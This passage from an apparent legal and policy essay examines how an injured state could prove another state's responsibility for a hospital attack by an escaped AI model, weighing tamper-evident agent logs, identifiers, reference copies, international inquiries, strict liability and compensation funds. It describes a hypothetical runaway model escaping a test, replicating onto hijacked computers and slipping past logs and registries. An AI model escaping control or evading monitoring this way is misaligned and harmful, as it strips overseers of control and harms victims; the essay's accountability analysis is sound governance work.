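State D's claim against State C is much closer to *Nauru* than to *Monetary Gold*, because whether State C ignored a warning does not depend on whether State A supervised its company. *Corfu Channel* supports this, since the Court judged Albania without ruling on the responsibility of whoever laid the mines. The *Monetary Gold* rule would be a serious obstacle if State D alleged that State A's cyber agency had attacked the hospital and that State C had knowingly helped, because State C's wrong would then depend on State A's.

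The rule could also affect how a court divides the loss. Judges would need only facts about servers to divide it by number of copies, but to divide it by fault they would have to say how badly States A and B had behaved. If State C has to pay only when State B also broke the law, judges would have to decide whether State B did. The approach in *Kingston* reduces the difficulty, because State C would have to prove that State B was innocent. If State C failed, the Court could say that the point was unproven, without finding State B in breach.

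Nollkaemper and colleagues want courts to apply *Monetary Gold* only when an absent state's responsibility would be the very subject of the judgment. Crawford stresses that the rule limits which cases a court may hear and does not determine who is responsible. So even if the rule kept State A's conduct out of court, State A could still owe reparation, which State D could seek through negotiation.

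## Arranging for evidence before harm occurs

State D's position would be much stronger if the company had kept a log that it could not secretly edit, if a neutral investigator had the right to read it, or if a treaty had excused State D from proving fault. Governments can arrange all of this before anything goes wrong.

### Logs that show tampering

An ordinary log is doubtful evidence when the company that wrote it may also have altered it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a recorder that makes alterations visible:

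1. The recorder intercepts each action an agent takes. It notes what the model proposed, which safety rules checked the proposal, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed.
2. The recorder links the entries mathematically in a chain, as other tamper-evident logs do.
3. After every 100 entries or so, the recorder condenses the batch into a single code and publishes it on a public blockchain. The company can't later substitute a different history, because its codes would not match.

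The tests used synthetic logs of 10,000 actions, tampered with at ten positions. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry depended on it. It also could not detect when a company kept two complete versions of the log. The full system detected every case, without false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds per action, and publishing the codes would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 actions, or about $2,000 a day for a thousand agents that each act once a second.

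Such a log would help State D trace the attack to the company and show how the model got out, which would help prove that a particular precaution would have stopped it. The log would not show what State A's officials knew.

The recorder is weakest during an escape. It misses any action that bypasses it, and nobody can trust entries written after the agent has taken over the machine. If the recorder publishes a code every 100 seconds, up to 100 seconds of entries before the takeover are unprotected too. If the company loses the log's contents, the published codes prove only that a log existed.

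What a log records matters as much as how well it is protected. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that one missing field can make a question unanswerable, however many entries there are. If the log has no field for human approval, it can't show whether anyone approved the test's internet connection. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some developers may forbid logging it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to keep the reasoning, along with the plans an agent rejected. State D would want the reasoning because it may show whether a person ordered the attack.

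Reconstructing a lost log is a poor substitute for keeping one. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a distinctive signal in each agent's text. It assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent in ordinary conditions, but only 22% to 24% after the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers.

None of this helps if the company deletes its logs before anyone knows there was an incident. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. A one-year retention period would have covered the Australian case, in which OpenAI took eight weeks to find the breach.

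If a government runs the model itself, the most useful document is the government's authorisation to deploy it, which may be secret even from parliament. Malik and colleagues examined six legislative oversight bodies and found that at most one could lawfully receive notice of such a deployment today.

### Identifiers and customer records

An identifier could shorten the tracing by linking an agent directly to someone responsible for it. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes a permanent identifier for each agent, tied to an accountable owner and stored both in a central database and on a blockchain. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would give every copy of an agent its own identifier, with a link to the parent. If such a system worked, State D could get from the hospital's logs to the company in one step.

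Few AI agents identify themselves reliably. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 and found that seven published stable identifying details, six imitated a person's browser, and only one signed its requests so that websites could verify them. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reported that, as of November 2026, agents still could not prove to websites what they were.

Even a good identifier system would mainly cover the agents that cause the least trouble. A runaway model has no reason to register its copies. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also warns that identifiers can be stolen, and a stolen one could point State D to the wrong country. Some identity systems work only on infrastructure that the identifier's issuer knows and controls (*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, 2025), which an escaped copy has left.

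*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisations admit only agents on a register that names a legally responsible person. That would at least make an unregistered agent easy to notice. But the hospital must still accept traffic from people and ordinary software, and an escaped model could pose as either.

In 2023 GovAI published a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that the US government should ensure that computing providers check who their customers are, much as banks do. State D would need the providers' customer records to show who rented each machine, when, and where it was, and to cover customers who only run models as well as those who train them.

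These checks take up providers' time and somewhat reduce customers' privacy, and customers who object can move to a country without them. Even if the named customer was only another victim, the record would show that a copy ran in State C on a given day.

### Reference copies of models

A court can compare a captured copy with the company's model only if the original still exists and the company provides it. States could require developers to store a copy of every advanced model, including versions they never release, before giving it tools or internet access.

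Chemical weapons investigators have used evidence collected before an attack. In 2017 they linked the sarin used in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun to Syria's stockpile by comparing it with samples of the stockpile that inspectors already had.

Keeping a one-terabyte model in ordinary cloud storage costs perhaps $20 a month, and even a thousand training versions would cost only about $20,000 a month. Security is a bigger problem, because an archive of every leading model would be a major target for thieves. Under a safer design, the developer would keep the weights and give a neutral body only a short code computed from them. After an incident, an expert could use the code to confirm that the developer had presented the same file, then run the comparison on the company's premises.

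A reference copy would also help with causation, because State D's experts could run the original alongside an altered copy. But a deposited code can't reveal a model that the developer never declared, and a model that a runaway system trained for itself would not be in the archive.

An escaped model may run where nobody keeps records. Blycha and colleagues cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026, which found that AI models may be able to replicate without a data centre. Copies running on hijacked office computers would have no agent log, valid identifier or customer record. A reference copy would still be useful because investigators could compare it with a suspect model wherever they captured it, but they would have to find the suspect first.

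### Three models for an independent inquiry

Records kept by a company in State A help State D only if somebody can make the company produce them and can judge whether they are complete. METR examined OpenAI's agents with the company's cooperation, which another developer might refuse. Three existing kinds of international inquiry could serve as models for a more dependable arrangement.

| | Air accident inquiry under Annex 13 | Chemical weapons attribution team | MH17 Joint Investigation Team |
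|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Prevent another accident, without assigning blame | Identify who used chemical weapons in Syria | Collect evidence for criminal trials |
| Who investigates | Usually the country where the accident happened | Staff of an international organisation | Police and prosecutors from five countries |
| Access | Wreckage and flight recorders, plus information from other states on request | Syria refused entry until its government fell | Late access to the wreckage, and little help from Russia |
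| Result | Final reports on 57% of 269 accidents from 2018 to 2023 | Six attacks attributed to the Assad government's forces in five reports | Three men convicted in their absence |

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft may each send a representative to the investigation. The investigating state should publish a final report within a year where practicable, but *Silence as Risk* (Stovold, Wilson and Bond, 2026) cites the figure of 57% and identifies parallel criminal proceedings as the most common reason for delay. National security and conflicts of interest also hold reports back.

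In March 2026 ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, amended the annex to make clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. It also encouraged states with a conflict of interest to hand the inquiry to another state or a regional body. The changes apply from November 2028, but states that ignore them still face no penalty.

For AI, the main difficulty is the location of the evidence. After a plane crash, the flight recorder is usually in the country that investigates. After the attack on the hospital, State D would have the equivalent of the wreckage, but the logs, which correspond to the flight recorder, would be on the company's servers in State A. An AI version of Annex 13 would therefore have to oblige State A to secure the logs and let State D's investigators examine them. It would also need to specify who leads the investigation when the escape, the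 copies and the damage are in different countries.

The ban on assigning blame encourages people to speak openly, but limits how a claimant can use the report. American law goes further and bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from civil suits for damages. An AI treaty could let courts use an investigator's factual findings while protecting what engineers said in interviews.

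**The attribution team** belongs to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of an earlier investigation at the UN Security Council. The OPCW's members then voted by 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and the team began work a year later, according to OPCW (2026). Syria had no veto over the inquiry but could still keep the investigators out. SNHR (2026), from a Syrian human rights group, describes how they had to work remotely.

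The remote inquiry into the 2018 attack on Douma was slow. It ran from January 2021 to December 2022 and applied the standard of "reasonable grounds", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. Syria had already dismissed an earlier finding as "fabricated", Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018* reports.

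A member of the OPCW's investigation team first entered Syria in February 2025, with an OPCW delegation, after the Assad government had fallen (OPCW, 2026). The team's fifth report, in January 2026, found the Syrian air force responsible for a chlorine attack more than nine years earlier. Access also allowed inspectors to find undeclared weapons and documents after the new government promised to help, according to Flatoff (2026) in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

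A similar team for AI would need staff who can examine models, the reference copies described above, and a treaty with enough members to create the team over the accused state's objections. It could publish an attribution without State A's cooperation. A court might give the attribution some weight, but the Myanmar judgment suggests it would be cautious about a finding made on "reasonable grounds".

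The Joint Investigation Team examined the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which killed 298 people over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine pooled their evidence, including intercepted calls, photographs and witness statements. A separate Dutch inquiry under Annex 13 established that a Buk missile had hit the aircraft, but left it to the criminal investigators to determine who fired it. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian, none of whom was in custody.

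The team was investigating individuals, but its work also helped build a case against the Russian state. In 2025 the ICAO Council found that Russia had broken the Chicago Convention, and the European Court of Human Rights held it responsible for the downing.

A joint team is the easiest of the three to copy for AI, because willing governments can set one up without a new treaty. State D could invite States B and C to contribute hosting records and police files. State C might hesitate, since its files could prove State D's case. If State A stayed out, the team would probably learn where the copies ran but not how they escaped.

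### Who might investigate AI incidents

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, announced a brief on the Hugging Face breach. The brief reviews incident reporting and independent scrutiny in fields such as aviation. Panel member Qinghua Lu said these practices need adapting for AI and may not be enough as agents improve.

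More concrete proposals concern national or European law. GovAI wants mandatory independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough, including those during training and testing. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach, but EU rules did not require an outside investigation. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), experts also called for a new US federal agency to investigate such cases.

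Neither proposal would create an international investigator. A US agency could still be very useful to State D if it could compel American companies to produce logs and had to share its findings with injured states. Without the duty to share, the best evidence would stay with the government that State D wants to sue.

### Presuming a breach when a state refuses access

A treaty could specify what happens if a state refuses to hand over records. Once an investigator had found a plausible link to State A, the investigator would request particular records by a deadline. If State A refused, a court would presume that State A had failed in its duty unless it proved otherwise.

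Trade law has a milder version. Under an annex to the World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies, a panel *should* draw adverse inferences when a party doesn't cooperate in gathering information. Writing the consequence into a treaty also partly answers the objection to judges shifting the burden on their own, because the states would have agreed to it.

The presumption would help State D prove what State A knew and failed to do. It should not extend to tracing, because a false trail could then lead to a presumption against an innocent but secretive state.

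States with AI companies would object on grounds of secrecy, but letting an agreed expert read the records on site would address much of that concern. A duty to keep records is just as important as access to them, because a government can't disclose records it never made.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, State D would not have to prove fault. The main precedent between states is the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the Earth's surface. In 1978 a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, partly under the Convention, without having to show that Soviet engineers had been careless. The Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million.

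The argument for a similar rule on AI is that the developer and its government hold most of the evidence needed to prove fault. State D took no part in the test and could not inspect the laboratory. State A allowed the activity, and could demand logs and insurance from the company and later recover the compensation from it.

Strict liability would also remove one of the hardest causal questions, which is whether better supervision would have changed the company's behaviour and contained the model. State D would still have to prove that the model came from State A and caused the loss.

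| What State D must prove | Due diligence claim against State A | Strict liability of State A | Compensation fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A runaway AI system caused the loss, and how large it was | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The system escaped from State A | Yes | Yes | No |
| State A knew, or should have known, of the danger | Yes | No | No |
| State A did too little | Yes | No | No |
| A proper effort would have avoided the loss | Yes | No | No |

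The second row is much harder to prove for a model than for a satellite. Space agencies track objects in orbit, and a 1975 treaty requires states to register them. In the earlier example, investigators who were 90% sure of each of five steps were only 59% sure of the whole chain. Strict liability doesn't change that figure. If logs, customer records and reference copies raised confidence in each step to 98%, confidence in the whole chain would rise to about 90%. Blycha and colleagues similarly warn that without new infrastructure, courts hearing claims against private defendants will be unable to follow the evidence to the person who should be liable.

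Disputes over causation would also continue. If someone retrained the model after it escaped, State A would say the altered copy was no longer its system. If a human criminal attacked the hospital on the same night, State D would have to separate the two attacks. A treaty would also have to specify whether lost data and cancelled operations count as damage, because the space treaty covers only death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property.

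The cost would fall on very few governments. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, US companies developed 21 and Chinese companies five. The US and China could fairly argue that launches are rare and a state can license each one, whereas thousands of companies run models every day. They would also object to paying indefinitely for harm done by an openly downloadable model that strangers have modified, or for damage to a hospital that ignored its security updates. The 1972 treaty excuses the launching state to the extent that the claimant was grossly negligent, and an AI treaty could do the same. The 1972 treaty doesn't cap compensation, but governments would probably insist on a cap for software that can damage thousands of networks at once.

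States might more readily accept a narrower rule that made them strictly liable, up to a fixed amount, only for advanced models that had never been released and that escaped from their territory. Host states such as B and C would still owe only due diligence, since it would be harsh to hold State B strictly liable for copies it did not know about. Even this rule would achieve little unless the United States and China joined.

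### Compensation funds

A fund can compensate victims when nobody can identify the state responsible. Companies that receive oil by sea finance an international fund for oil spills, which pays even when nobody knows which tanker caused the pollution. The claimant still has to prove that the oil came from a ship. A similar AI fund, perhaps financed by a levy on large developers and computing providers, could cover the $10 million of damage from the 100 copies that nobody located.

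State D would have to prove that a runaway AI system did the damage, which could be difficult. Victims of ordinary hackers would have a reason to blame an AI system, so the fund would need its own investigators. The fund might also run out of money. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the oil fund at first paid claimants only 15% of their losses, because it expected claims far above its limit.

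Developers' home states might prefer a fund to strict liability, since a fund pays victims without declaring any government at fault. But if State D also wanted a ruling that State A had broken the law, a fund would not provide one. The United States, which would be the most important contributor, might not take part, since it never joined the international oil fund and runs its own.
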